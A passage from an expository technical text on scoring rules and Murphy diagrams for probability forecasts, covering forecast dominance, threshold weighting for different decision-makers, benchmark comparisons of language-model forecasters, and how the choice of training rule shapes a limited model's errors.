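A and B each make the best possible use of what they can distinguish, so their curves cross only because each knows something the other doesn't. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove in *The Role of the Information Set for Forecasting* that the curves of two *ideal* forecasters cannot cross if one knows everything the other knows. A forecaster is ideal if their forecasts equal the true probability given their information. A user can always ignore extra information, so having it cannot raise the lowest achievable expected loss at any threshold. A forecaster who could distinguish all four kinds of event would therefore dominate both A and B, and both of them dominate a forecaster who cannot tell any of the kinds apart and always says 30%.

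Nested information is sufficient for dominance but not necessary. Krüger and Ziegel (2019), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, give the exact condition for two calibrated forecasters: one dominates the other if and only if its forecasts are more spread out, in a sense called convex order. A formula from Delong and Wüthrich shows why spread matters. For a calibrated forecaster, the height of the Murphy curve at threshold $t$ is

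$$(1-t)\,r-\text{average of }\max(p-t,\,0).$$

The first term is the loss from never acting. The second is the average amount by which the forecasts exceed the threshold, which is how much using them reduces that loss. One calibrated forecaster dominates another if this reduction is at least as large at every threshold. At a threshold of 10%, A reduces the loss by 0.22 per question and B by 0.20. At 50%, A doesn't reduce it at all and B reduces it by 0.025. Neither dominates, because A's forecasts are more spread out at the bottom of the scale and B's at the top. B scores better under the Brier rule because its forecasts have the larger variance overall.

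This condition requires calibration, because a forecaster could also spread out its forecasts by adding random noise. One uncalibrated forecaster can still dominate another. Krüger and Ziegel consider two forecasters who have the same information and make random errors that are symmetric around the ideal forecast and unrelated to the outcome. If one forecaster's errors tend to be smaller, it dominates the other.

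Outside such cases, rankings often depend on the rule. Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that all of the standard rules must agree if the forecasters have nested information, use correct models and have no estimation error, and that they can disagree if any one of these conditions fails. His examples concern forecasts of numerical averages, for which the theory is much the same:

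- **Different information.** One forecaster sees a weak signal that varies all the time, and another sees a rare but strong signal of a crisis, which greatly lowers the outcome. Both use their signals perfectly. Rules that emphasize low outcomes favour the crisis forecaster, and rules that emphasize high outcomes favour the other.
- **Too little data.** Two forecasters fit models to the last 36 months of data. One uses the correct model, which has six numbers to estimate, and the other uses a simpler, incorrect model with three. The correct model wins under squared error, but the simpler one wins under rules that put much more weight on one end of the scale.

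A simulation by the Australian Bureau of Meteorology shows that two proper scores can rank forecasters differently when one uses a mistaken model. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) compares forecasts of when 10,000 products would fail. Each product's lifetime was the sum of three random parts. One forecaster knew the first part and used it perfectly. Another knew the first two parts but assumed that the third would last three times as long, on average, as it did. The first forecaster had the better continuous ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to whole distributions (0.949 against 1.001). The second had the better logarithmic score (1.429 against 1.858). Lower is better for both scores.

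Two language models from different developers usually have different training data and search tools, and neither uses its information perfectly. Their Murphy curves may therefore cross even if their average Brier scores are the same. Ehm and colleagues analysed an artificial dataset in which ten forecasters answered 21 questions about world events, and found dominance in only three of the 45 possible pairs. Delong and Wüthrich also consider dominance very rare in practice for calibrated forecasts.

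### Difference plots and sampling error

When there are only two forecasters, subtracting one Murphy curve from the other makes small gaps easier to see. If both forecasts for a question are on the same side of the threshold, the user takes the same action with either, and the difference in cost is zero. If the threshold is between them, the user acts on the higher forecast only. The cost of following the lower forecast minus the cost of following the higher one is then

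$$(1-t)\,y-t\,(1-y)=y-t.$$

The height of the difference plot at any threshold depends only on the questions where the two forecasts are on opposite sides of that threshold. The plot is a straight line between neighbouring forecast values, so an analyst can establish dominance in a dataset by checking it just below and just above each forecast value.

One forecaster may dominate another in a dataset by luck, so Ehm and colleagues add a 95% confidence band to the difference plot. At thresholds where the band excludes zero, the data give good evidence of a real difference. Ehm and colleagues compared a survey of professional forecasters with a statistical model based on the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Both forecast whether the US economy would shrink in the current quarter, over 186 quarters. The survey had a lower average loss at every threshold, but the band excluded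 zero only at low thresholds. This is good evidence that the survey is better for users who act on a small risk of recession, but its advantage for other users is uncertain.

These bands apply to one threshold at a time. Even if two forecasters were equally good, the band would exclude zero somewhere on the plot more than 5% of the time, because the plot covers many thresholds. Errors in neighbouring quarters tend to be related, and the bands allow for this. AI forecasts would need a similar adjustment if several questions concerned the same news story.

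The data provide the least evidence at extreme thresholds. Suppose that A and B answer 400 questions, 100 of each kind. At a threshold of 2.5%, their forecasts lead to different actions only on the 100 questions with a true probability of 2%, where A says 2% and B says 10%. A's forecasts are better for users with this threshold. On average, two of those 100 events happen, but there is about a 32% chance that three or more happen, which would make B appear better. The logarithmic rule gives this threshold about ten times as much weight as a threshold of 50%, so a few rare events can have a large effect on an average logarithmic score.

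The average over all thresholds can be noisy too. B's true advantage in Brier score is 0.0018 per question, and detecting a gap that small with a 95% confidence interval would take about 7,000 independent questions.

Gaps at extreme thresholds are also hard to see, because most Murphy curves approach zero at both ends. Plotting the threshold as log-odds, $\ln(t/(1-t))$, helps by stretching the ends of the scale. The area under the curve is then the average logarithmic score.

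### Forecasting solar flares

Dimitriadis and colleagues drew Murphy diagrams for the solar-flare forecasts mentioned earlier. The forecasts covered 577 days in 2016 and 2017, and flares of the relevant size occurred on 30.3% of those days. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had a lower curve than the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold. NOAA's forecasts were therefore the better choice for all users, however they weighed missed flares against false alarms.

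The curves for the Korean agency and Trinity College Dublin crossed. Dublin's forecasts had lower loss at thresholds up to about 30%, and the Korean forecasts had lower loss at thresholds above 50%. At 50% the two were almost equal, with 27.3% of the Korean forecasts and 27.5% of Dublin's on the wrong side of the threshold. A satellite operator who takes precautions at a 10% risk would have done better with Dublin, and one who waits for a 70% risk would have done better with the Korean agency. The diagram does not rank the two forecasters overall, because that ranking depends on how much weight each threshold gets. A training reward has to fix those weights because it must turn each forecast into a single number.

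A Murphy curve doesn't show whether a forecaster does badly because of poor calibration or poor discrimination, since both raise the curve. To separate them, Dimitriadis and colleagues replaced each forecast with the frequency of flares observed at similar forecasts, ensuring that higher forecasts never received lower frequencies. The resulting improvement in the average Brier score measures miscalibration. The recalibrated forecasts' advantage over a constant forecast of 30.3%, which scores 0.211, measures discrimination.

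| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Miscalibration (lower is better) | Discrimination (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 |
| Korean agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 |
| Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 |

Dublin was better than the Korean agency at telling which days would have flares, but its probabilities were less well calibrated. After recalibration, its Brier score would have been about 0.159, compared with 0.176 for the Korean agency. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the recalibration used outcomes from the same days. They still suggest that Dublin's forecasts would be more useful to anyone able to recalibrate them.

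The calculation is a modern version of the *Murphy decomposition*, which is named after the same person as the Murphy diagram but is a different tool. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, uses the traditional version, which sorts each agent's 350 forecasts into ten equal ranges. Dimitriadis and colleagues avoid fixed ranges because the choice of boundaries can change the results considerably.

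## Which decision-makers each rule serves

A trainer who knows who will use a model's forecasts can set the weight function at each threshold in proportion to the total amount those users have at stake in decisions made there. Suppose 10,000 gardeners each have $20 at stake on a frost forecast and act when the forecast reaches about 30%, while one fruit company has $2 million at stake and acts at about 3%. The weight near 3% should then be ten times the weight near 30%. Counting in dollars gives rich users more influence than poor ones, so a public agency might prefer to count decisions or lives.

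### The population behind each rule

A trainer who picks a standard scoring rule without considering who will use the forecasts is still assuming a particular mix of users. Under the Brier rule, users who act at a probability threshold between 1% and 2% have as much at stake in total as users whose threshold is between 50% and 51%. Few real groups of users have stakes spread this evenly, but the rule does give weight to every threshold.

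The logarithmic rule spreads its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold, the probability at which a decision-maker acts. Thresholds from 0.1% to 1% carry about as much weight as thresholds from 1% to 9%, or from 9% to 51%. The rule therefore gives much of its weight to people who guard against rare disasters, such as dam operators. By symmetry, it gives just as much to people who act only when nearly certain, such as a demolition crew that must be 99.9% sure that a building is empty.

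The spherical rule puts slightly more weight on probabilities near 50% than on extreme ones. Beta(8,8), one of the five rules that Turtel and colleagues compared, favours the middle much more strongly. About 97% of its weight lies between 25% and 75%, and only about 0.003% lies below 10%. It suits people for whom the two possible mistakes are about equally bad, such as a newspaper editor who must print one of two front pages before an election result is known.

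How much these differences matter depends on the questions. If every forecast and every true probability lies between 20% and 80%, the logarithmic weight varies only between 4 and 6.25 over the relevant thresholds, so the logarithmic and Brier rules serve nearly the same users. The rules differ more on questions with extreme probabilities.

### The bettor who maximizes growth

A *Kelly bettor*, who bets to maximize the long-run growth rate of wealth, has exactly the logarithmic rule's weights. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, mention this link as an argument for the rule.

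Suppose a market sells a "yes" contract for a price $m$ and a "no" contract for $1-m$, and the correct one pays $1. The bettor puts a share $f$ of their wealth on "yes" and the rest on "no". (Buying equal numbers of both contracts is the same as holding cash, so this covers cautious bets too.) Their wealth is multiplied by $f/m$ if the event happens and by $(1-f)/(1-m)$ if it does not. Since these multipliers compound from one bet to the next, long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms. For a bettor who believes $p$, that average is

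$$p\ln\frac{f}{m}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-f}{1-m}.$$

Its slope in $f$ is $p/f-(1-p)/(1-f)$, which is zero at $f=p$. The best share to put on "yes" is therefore the bettor's own probability, whatever the price. Setting $f=p$, the logarithm of wealth changes by

$$S_{\log}(p,y)-S_{\log}(m,y),$$

which is the forecaster's logarithmic reward minus the reward that the market price would have earned as a forecast.

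When two Kelly bettors face the same prices, the market's term cancels when their growth rates are compared, so the one whose forecasts have the better logarithmic score gets richer. The earlier forecasts of 1% and 22%, made when the true probability was 10%, differ in logarithmic regret by 0.094. After ten such bets, a bettor who followed the 22% forecasts would typically have about 2.6 times as much money as one who followed the 1% forecasts.

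A Kelly bettor's bet can be built up in small steps, each a simple decision with its own threshold. Raising the share on "yes" from $t$ to $t+dt$ adds $dt/t$ to the logarithm of wealth if the event happens and subtracts $dt/(1-t)$ if it does not. This step raises the expected logarithm of wealth only if the true probability is above $t$, so its threshold is $t$. The two amounts add up to $dt/(t(1-t))$, which is the logarithmic rule's weight at threshold $t$.

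An infinite penalty for false certainty makes sense for a bettor who splits all their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to the probabilities they believe. If they give an event a 0% chance, they put everything on "no", and if the event happens they can never bet again. Most users of forecasts risk only a small part of what they own on any one question, so the penalty is harder to justify for them.

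### A reviewer who acts at 1%

A reviewer at a drug regulator decides which reports of side effects to investigate. If a needless investigation costs $1,000 and missing a real harm costs $99,000 more than catching it, the reviewer should investigate whenever the probability of harm is above 1%.

The Brier rule puts only 1.5% of its weight on thresholds between 0.5% and 2%, the range within a factor of two of the reviewer's own. The spherical rule puts 0.8% there, and Beta(8,8) puts practically none. Even Beta(2,8), which is known for favoring low probabilities, puts only 1.2% there. The logarithmic rule puts the most weight in this range, 10%, if forecasts are clipped to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

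Suppose a model assigns a 0.5% probability of harm to a class of reports whose true probability is 3%. The reviewer skips them all, which costs an average of $2,000 more per report than checking them. The same model assigns 40% to another class whose true probability is 50%. That error costs the reviewer nothing, because the reviewer would check those reports at either probability.

| Error | Reviewer's loss | Brier regret | Logarithmic regret |
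|---|---|---|---|
| Says 0.5%, truth is 3% | $2,000 | 0.0006 | 0.029 |
| Says 40%, truth is 50% | $0 | 0.0100 | 0.020 |

If the two classes are equally common and training can fix only one error, fixing the one that makes no difference to the reviewer raises the Brier reward 16 times as much as fixing the one that does. The logarithmic reward rises slightly more when training fixes the error that matters to the reviewer.

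### Choosing weights in weather forecasting and medicine

Some weather services already publish forecasts in categories, and the boundaries between categories are natural places to put a scoring rule's weight. In its thunderstorm outlooks for emergency services and others, the Australian Bureau of Meteorology labels the chance of a storm "nil" below 9.5%, "possible" from 9.5% to 29.5%, and "likely" above that. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2024) evaluates these forecasts with a score called FIRM, which puts all its weight on those two boundaries. With equal weights, if a storm comes, the penalty is 3.22 points for a "nil" outlook and 1.41 for "possible". If no storm comes, the penalty is 0.78 for "likely" and 0.19 for "possible".

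One study compared an automated system with the official public forecasts, which meteorologists produce by editing the automated ones. For next-day forecasts over the tropical seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23, the official forecasts had the better Brier score, but the automated ones had a very slightly better FIRM score. The scores disagreed because of how meteorologists edited the forecasts. When the outlook said "possible", they often cut the probability to just under 30% to keep the two products consistent. A Murphy diagram showed that this helped people with decision thresholds from 30% to 53% and harmed people with thresholds from about 22% to just under 30%. FIRM puts half its weight on the upper of its two category boundaries, 29.5%, which is in the harmed range. If that boundary had been 35%, the official forecasts would have had the better FIRM score however the weight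 was split between the two boundaries.

The two systems' FIRM scores differed by only about 0.003 points, so this is weak evidence that the automated system was better for the bureau's purposes. It is better evidence that a small editing habit can help some users while hurting others. A newer automated system beat both under either score.

In medicine, patients with the same disease can have different thresholds for treatment. *Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) gives the example of cancer surgery, which may be worthwhile for a younger patient at a 10% risk of progression but for an older one only at 20%. At a predicted risk of 15%, only the younger patient should have the operation. The paper therefore treats the weight function as the distribution of thresholds among patients. If missing a case is typically seven times as bad as treating someone needlessly, the weight should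 peak at one-eighth, as it does with both Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15). Beta(3,15) is narrower, so it suits a more uniform group of patients or a researcher who is more certain of that ratio.

One suggested way to find the distribution of treatment thresholds is to adapt a method for eliciting a single threshold. Researchers would show physicians a representative set of patients with their estimated risks and ask each physician which patients they would treat. The risk level at which a physician starts to treat is that physician's threshold.

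In one simulation, two perfectly calibrated models had the same AUC (0.831) and the same Brier score. Under Beta(2,5), which emphasizes low thresholds, one scored 0.073 and the other 0.096, where lower is better. A third model raised the better model's risks when they were above 30% and lowered them when they were below. A score based only on a 30% threshold was the same for this model and the original, because every patient stayed on the same side of the threshold. Under Beta(2,5), the altered model scored slightly worse (0.076 against 0.073). Spreading the weight over a range of thresholds therefore helps penalize errors that don't affect a score based on only one.

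The exact shape of the Beta distribution may not matter much. In an example based on data from a prostate cancer study, Zhu and colleagues found that Beta(2,8) and Beta(3,15) ranked the models the same way, while the ordinary Brier score and Beta(4,3), which emphasizes thresholds above 50%, ranked them differently.

Multiplying the Brier penalty by seven whenever the event happens makes the rule improper, which is the main problem with using it as a training reward. A forecaster who believes the probability is 12.5% would get the best expected score by reporting 50%. Zhu and colleagues reject weighting by outcome for other reasons, because it does not fit the decision model and is hard to interpret. Weighting the thresholds instead reflects the same concern about missed cases without rewarding exaggeration.

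### Different measures, different winners

Prophet Arena, a benchmark that asks language models to forecast events traded on the prediction market Kalshi, publishes three measures side by side. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 1,367 events, about three-quarters of them in sports. Every model saw the same news and market prices. The figures below are for five models from that year, with ranks among the five in brackets. Newer models have since replaced them.

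| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error (lower is better) | Return on $1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 (1) | 0.042 (2) | $0.943 (1) |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (2) | 0.043 (3) | $0.864 (4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 (3) | 0.041 (1) | $0.909 (2) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 (4) | 0.067 (5) | $0.883 (3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 (5) | 0.060 (4) | $0.805 (5) |
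| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | $0.899 |

The market's prices had a better Brier score than four of the five models, but a worse calibration error than all five. Grok 4 ranked second on Brier score but fourth on returns. Even GPT-5 lost about six cents on the dollar.

The return column is a threshold score. On each question, the simulated bettor spends $1 on "yes" if the model's probability is at least the market price and $1 on "no" otherwise, so the market price is the decision threshold. At a price $m$, choosing wrongly forgoes a payout of $1/m$ if the event happens and $1/(1-m)$ if it does not. These add up to $1/(m(1-m))$, the same weight that the logarithmic rule gives to a threshold of $m$. A question priced at 2% therefore carries about 13 times the weight of one priced at 50%. Unlike a Kelly bettor, the simulated bettor spends the full dollar even when the model barely disagrees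 with the market.

A few long shots can move such an average a lot, and the confidence intervals for the returns range from ±$0.04 to ±$0.10. GPT-5 clearly earned more than Llama 4 Scout, but the order of the three models between them could be due to chance. The disagreement between the Brier and calibration columns is less surprising, because calibration error is not a proper score and does not measure discrimination.

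### Arguments for a single default

Trainers who cannot find out their users' costs can choose weights that guard against the worst case or use a default. Practitioners have not settled on a default. According to *Scoring Rules*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the forecasting platform Metaculus uses only logarithmic scores, while its rival Good Judgment Open compares each forecaster's Brier score with the community's.

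The classic argument for the logarithmic rule is that it is *local*, meaning that the score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, no other proper rule has this property. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2007) examines five years of Stanford exams in which students assigned probabilities to four possible answers. It shows that under the Brier and spherical rules, which are not local, a student could give the correct answer a lower probability than a classmate did and still score at least as well. On one question, about 30% of the class would have been involved in such a case.

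The locality argument does not help in choosing a rule for yes-or-no questions. The probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other, so every proper rule depends only on the probability given to what happened. Bickel accordingly finds that the three standard rules always rank forecasts of a single yes-or-no question in the same order. They disagree only when scores are averaged over several questions, and locality gives no reason to prefer one rule's average over another's.

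Bickel's other argument concerns forecasters who dislike risk. If they are paid by score, they may shade their reports towards 50% to avoid a very bad result. In most of the cases he calculated, the maximum distortion was smallest under the logarithmic rule and greatest under the spherical rule. With two outcomes and moderate stakes, the logarithmic rule distorted reports by at most about three percentage points. This is a reason to use the logarithmic rule when paying human experts, but it does not apply to a forecaster that maximizes its average reward.

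The logarithmic rule also penalizes false certainty severely, which its supporters like and Selten considered a fault. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, replies to such critics that nobody should give zero probability to something possible. This is fair advice to forecasters, but it doesn't settle how large the penalty should be when an event forecast at 0.1% happens.

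The Brier rule's main attraction is that its penalty cannot exceed 1, so one bad miss has a limited effect on the average score. A forecast of 0.1% for an event that happens is penalized about as much as four forecasts of 50% combined under the Brier rule, and about ten under the logarithmic rule. The drawback of this stability is that the Brier rule barely penalizes the errors that matter to the drug reviewer.

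Supporters of the Brier rule also point to its symmetry. Savage and Selten proved that it is the only standard rule whose regret stays the same when the forecast and the true probability are swapped. Saying 1% when the truth is 5% is as bad as saying 5% when the truth is 1%. Under the logarithmic rule, the regrets are 0.041 and 0.025. The Brier rule's symmetry follows from giving every threshold the same weight, which is not a neutral choice. Both errors mislead people with thresholds between 1% and 5%, but the first harms those near 1% most and the second harms those near 5% most. The two errors are therefore equally bad only if those groups have equal amounts at stake.

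Machete compares how each rule scores two forecasts that are equally far from the true probability, one too high and one too low. If the true probability is 10%, forecasts of 5% and 15% have the same Brier regret. The logarithmic regret is 0.021 for 5% and 0.011 for 15%, so the forecast closer to 50% does better. Under the spherical rule, the more confident forecast does better, with a regret of 0.0015 for 5% and 0.0019 for 15%. Machete proves that this pattern holds for any true probability other than 50%.

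The weights explain Machete's result, as they did for the forecasts of 1% and 22%. The logarithmic rule puts more weight between 5% and 10% than between 10% and 15%, and the spherical rule puts less. The same reasoning applies to rules that Machete did not consider. The weight of Beta(2,8) falls steadily above 12.5%, so when the true probability is well above that, a forecast that is too high scores better than one that is too low by the same amount. If the true probability is 70%, for example, the more confident of the two forecasts scores better.

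Machete recommends the logarithmic rule for forecasts of drought in Britain, where underestimating a rare risk could leave water companies unprepared. He recommends the spherical rule for forecasts of extreme inflation, because exaggerating the risk could set off panic buying. The drought example fits the threshold model well, but the inflation example does not, because publishing the forecast could push up prices, as in the earlier bank-run example.

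### How far the choice changes conclusions

The choice among the standard rules can change how forecasters rank, although researchers have often reported that it hardly matters. In Bickel's exam data, student rankings by total score under any two of the three rules had a correlation of at least 0.99. But when Merkle and Steyvers ranked ten members of the public who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events on a website, the Brier and logarithmic rankings had a correlation of only 0.15. One person who often gave extreme forecasts came third under the Brier rule and last under the logarithmic rule. Another came sixth under the Brier rule and first under Beta(9,3), which emphasizes high thresholds.

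With ten people and 21 questions, a few confident mistakes can reorder the whole list, so the figure of 0.15 may be unusually low. The exam figures may be unusually high because the students knew their instructor would use the logarithmic rule, and so had good reason to avoid the extreme forecasts on which the rules disagree most.

A larger comparison in the same paper tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many people's forecasts beats most individual forecasters. Under the Brier rule, the average beat 519 of 624 forecasters. Under Beta(0.4, 3.45), which emphasizes low thresholds, it beat only 333, or 53%. The questions were worded so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The average did well when nothing changed but badly when something did, and the Beta rule penalizes those misses heavily.

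Merkle and Steyvers suggest choosing a rule from the Beta family by first setting $a/(a+b)$ to the relative cost of a false alarm, then making $a+b$ larger the more certain the evaluator is of that cost. In their data, the size of $a+b$ made little difference when the relative cost was between 20% and 80%, and more when it was extreme.

Beta(1,99) is one rule that fits the drug reviewer's relative cost of 1%. It puts 47% of its weight on thresholds between 0.5% and 2%, compared with 1.5% for the Brier rule. But only about 0.003% of its weight lies above 10%, so it gives practically the same score to forecasts of 20% and 90%. Merkle and Steyvers call such rules "practically non-strict". A model trained with this rule would get almost no training signal for distinguishing 20% from 90%, and its forecasts could be useless to anyone whose threshold for acting is 50%.

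## What a limited model gives up under each rule

The weights in a scoring rule affect a trained model only if reducing one of its errors means increasing another. Suppose a model has a separate adjustable number for each kind of event, and 3 of the 100 training questions of one kind resolved yes. The slope of the total cost on those questions, as the forecast $p$ changes, is

$$97\,p\,w(p)-3\,(1-p)\,w(p)=(100p-3)\,w(p).$$

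This is zero at a forecast of 3%, whatever the weights, so the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules all lead to 3%, as does the lopsided Beta(1,99). With more questions, the observed frequency approaches the true probability, and so does the forecast of a model this flexible under any strictly proper rule.

Real models use the same parameters to forecast many kinds of event, so a change that improves the forecast for one kind also alters the forecasts for others. The scoring rule's weights determine which errors remain.

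### The gradient in log-odds

Many models first compute an unrestricted number $z$, the log-odds, and convert it to a probability with the logistic function $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training nudges $z$ in whichever direction lowers the cost, by an amount proportional to the slope

$$\frac{dC}{dz}=(p-y)\,w(p)\,p(1-p).$$

The product $(p-y)\,w(p)$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the forecast, and $p(1-p)$ is the rate at which the forecast changes with $z$. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) gives the general formula for any smooth conversion of $z$ to a probability. Averaging over outcomes replaces $y$ with the true probability $q$.

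Under the logarithmic rule, $w(p)=1/(p(1-p))$, so the last two factors cancel and the slope is $p-y$. Under the Brier rule, the slope is $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$, which shrinks toward zero as the forecast approaches 0 or 1. The table shows the size of the slope when the event happens. The values are comparable only within a column.

| Forecast | Logarithmic | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
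| 10% | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

When an event happens, a gradient step under the logarithmic rule moves the log-odds about twice as far if the forecast was 0.1% as it does if the forecast was 50%. Under the Brier rule, the step from 0.1% is about 125 times smaller than the step from 50%. A model that starts out confidently wrong can therefore stay wrong for a long time under the Brier rule, even if it is flexible enough to match the truth eventually.

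The fading slope also makes the loss harder to minimise. If the loss is convex in $z$, meaning that its slope never falls as $z$ rises, training a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of its inputs cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. Reid and Williamson derive an exact test for convexity. For a logistic output and a rule from the Beta family, the loss is convex exactly when $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 0. The logarithmic and boosting rules meet this condition. The Brier rule does not, and neither does any other Beta rule with a positive $a$ or $b$, including all those that concentrate weight around a chosen threshold.

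These slopes apply when the training algorithm differentiates the score directly. Reinforcement learning, which only compares the rewards of sampled attempts, works differently.

### Three events and two adjustable numbers

Suppose three equally common kinds of event have true probabilities of 2%, 30% and 40%. The model sees a single input $x$, which is −1, 0 or 1 for the three kinds, and its log-odds must lie on a straight line, $z=a+bx$. The true log-odds are −3.89, −0.85 and −0.41, which do not lie on a line, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ gets all three right. With unlimited data, training leads to these forecasts:

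| Training rule | Truth 2% | Truth 30% | Truth 40% | Logarithmic regret | Brier regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 7.0% | 19.9% | 45.0% | 0.0201 | 0.0051 |
| Brier | 9.7% | 22.1% | 42.8% | 0.0224 | 0.0043 |

Each model has the lower average regret under the rule that trained it. The model trained with the logarithmic rule has a smaller error on the unlikely event than the Brier-trained model, 5.0 percentage points instead of 7.7, but larger errors on the two likelier events, 10.1 and 5.0 points instead of 7.9 and 2.8.

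The difference comes from the gradient. At the best $a$ and $b$, the slopes for the three kinds of event must balance. For a straight line through three evenly spaced points, this means the two outer slopes are equal and the middle one is twice as large with the opposite sign. Under the logarithmic rule, the slopes equal the errors, which round to +5.0, −10.1 and +5.0 points. The Brier rule multiplies each error by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.088 for the unlikely event and 0.245 for the likeliest. A point of error therefore counts about a third as much on the unlikely event as on the likeliest, so the best fit can have a larger error on the unlikely event.

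The choice of rule changes decisions for only a few users, those whose decision thresholds fall between the two models' forecasts for an event. The logarithmic model is better for users with thresholds between 7.0% and 9.7%. For example, someone with a threshold of 8% should ignore the unlikely event, and would do so on the logarithmic model's forecast of 7.0% but not on the Brier model's 9.7%. The Brier model is better for users with thresholds between 19.9% and 22.1%, who should act on the 30% event, and between 42.8% and 45.0%, who should not act on the 40% event.

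Changing the model can help more than changing the rule. If the trainer adds a term in $x^2$, the model has three adjustable numbers for three kinds of event, and both rules give 2%, 30% and 40%. Even with two numbers, a straight line in the probabilities does better here than one in the log-odds. Brier training gives 5%, 24% and 43%, with a regret of 0.0018. But the same line would give a probability of −14% at $x=-2$.

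### Tailoring a rule to one decision

Users with a threshold of 25% should act on the 30% event, but they won't if they rely on either logistic model, because the forecasts of 19.9% and 22.1% are both below their threshold. Buja and colleagues propose *tailoring* the rule for such users by concentrating its weight around their threshold. They credit the idea to Hand and Vinciotti, who in 2003 fitted a logistic model by giving extra weight to cases whose estimated probabilities were near the threshold. Buja and colleagues point out that this amounts to training on a proper rule with a peaked weight function.

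One of their illustrations for a 25% threshold is Beta(1,3). In the three-event example it is too mild to help, giving forecasts of 8.5%, 21.9% and 45.8%. The narrower Beta(5,15), which has the same average threshold, has a drastic effect:

| Training rule | Truth 2% | Truth 30% | Truth 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,3) | 8.5% | 21.9% | 45.8% |
| Beta(5,15) | 2.0% | 30.0% | 90.0% |

Users with a threshold of 25% now make the right decision every time, but the trade-off is that the model forecasts 90% for an event that happens 40% of the time. Beta(5,15) puts only about 1% of its weight above 50%, so this large error barely worsens the model's score. A user with a threshold of 60% would act on the forecast and lose 0.20 on average each time.

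The users in this example have a simpler remedy. The logarithmic model ranks the three kinds of event correctly, so they could keep its forecasts and act whenever one exceeds 15%. Other users would still have reasonable forecasts.

Moving the cut-off doesn't always correct a limited model's decisions. *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* (Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in which the true log-odds are $2x_1/x_2$. For any threshold, the correct boundary between cases that call for action and cases that do not is a straight line whose slope depends on the threshold. A linear model trained on the logarithmic rule ignores $x_2$, so its boundary is always vertical. Changing the cut-off moves this boundary sideways but cannot tilt it. A linear model trained for the particular decision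 can learn the correct slope.

The experiments used linear models, 500 examples per dataset and 100 random repetitions. In the constructed example, where the penalty for a missed event is five times that for a false alarm, the average penalty was 0.412 after logarithmic training and 0.395 after a search for the best cut-off. With a weighted hinge loss, which trains the model only to choose an action, it was 0.353. On a dataset of German credit applications, the corresponding penalties were 0.796, 0.685 and 0.625. The hinge loss had little or no advantage on two tasks with three outcomes, and the gap narrowed when a four-layer neural network replaced the linear model.

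That last result is consistent with Buja and colleagues, who expect tailoring to help rigid models, such as linear ones, the most. They describe one exception among flexible models, decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no splits and can benefit from tailoring when the user cares only about extreme probabilities. A rule that puts more and more weight on high probabilities produces lopsided trees that split off one group of cases at a time and are unusually easy to interpret.

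### When training on the target score pays

In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) used forecasts of financial returns to test the expectation that training on the score that matters to the user gives the best result on that score. Their simulated market had occasional extreme days and long spells of high volatility, but the forecasting model assumed bell-shaped shocks and used only the previous day's return. They fitted the model using several proper scores, including one focused on the lowest 10% of returns and one on the highest 10%. These tail scores apply the logarithmic rule in full when the return lands in the chosen tail. Otherwise, they score only the total probability the forecast gave to returns outside that tail.

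The table shows average scores over 5,000 later days in the market with the most extreme shocks. Higher is better.

| Training score | Logarithmic score | Lower-tail score | Upper-tail score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −2.335 | −0.568 | −0.574 |
| Lower tail | −2.752 | −0.520 | −0.960 |
| Upper tail | −2.736 | −0.957 | −0.513 |

The model did best on each score when it was trained on that score. The gain in one tail came with a much larger loss in the other, as with the 90% forecast under Beta(5,15). When the simulated shocks were close to bell-shaped, so the model was nearly right about them, the gain in the lower tail shrank from 0.048 to 0.001.

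A model can also be too rigid to benefit from the choice of rule. Martin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the centre of the forecast fixed at zero, so that the model could no longer shift towards the tail it was supposed to fit. On the lower-tail score, the model then got −0.565 when trained on that score and −0.564 when trained on the upper-tail score. In the three-event example, the extreme case is a model that must give the same forecast for all three kinds of event. Every strictly proper rule then leads to a forecast of 24%, the overall frequency.

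The benefit of training on a special score therefore depends on the model being wrong but still able to adjust in the direction that the score rewards. Martin and colleagues found that when the model is nearly right, the logarithmic rule can be the better choice even for a user who cares about another score. In one simulation they combined three simple models, and the combination trained on the logarithmic rule did best on all six scores they tried, including the four tail scores. This is probably because logarithmic training uses limited data most efficiently when the model is correct.

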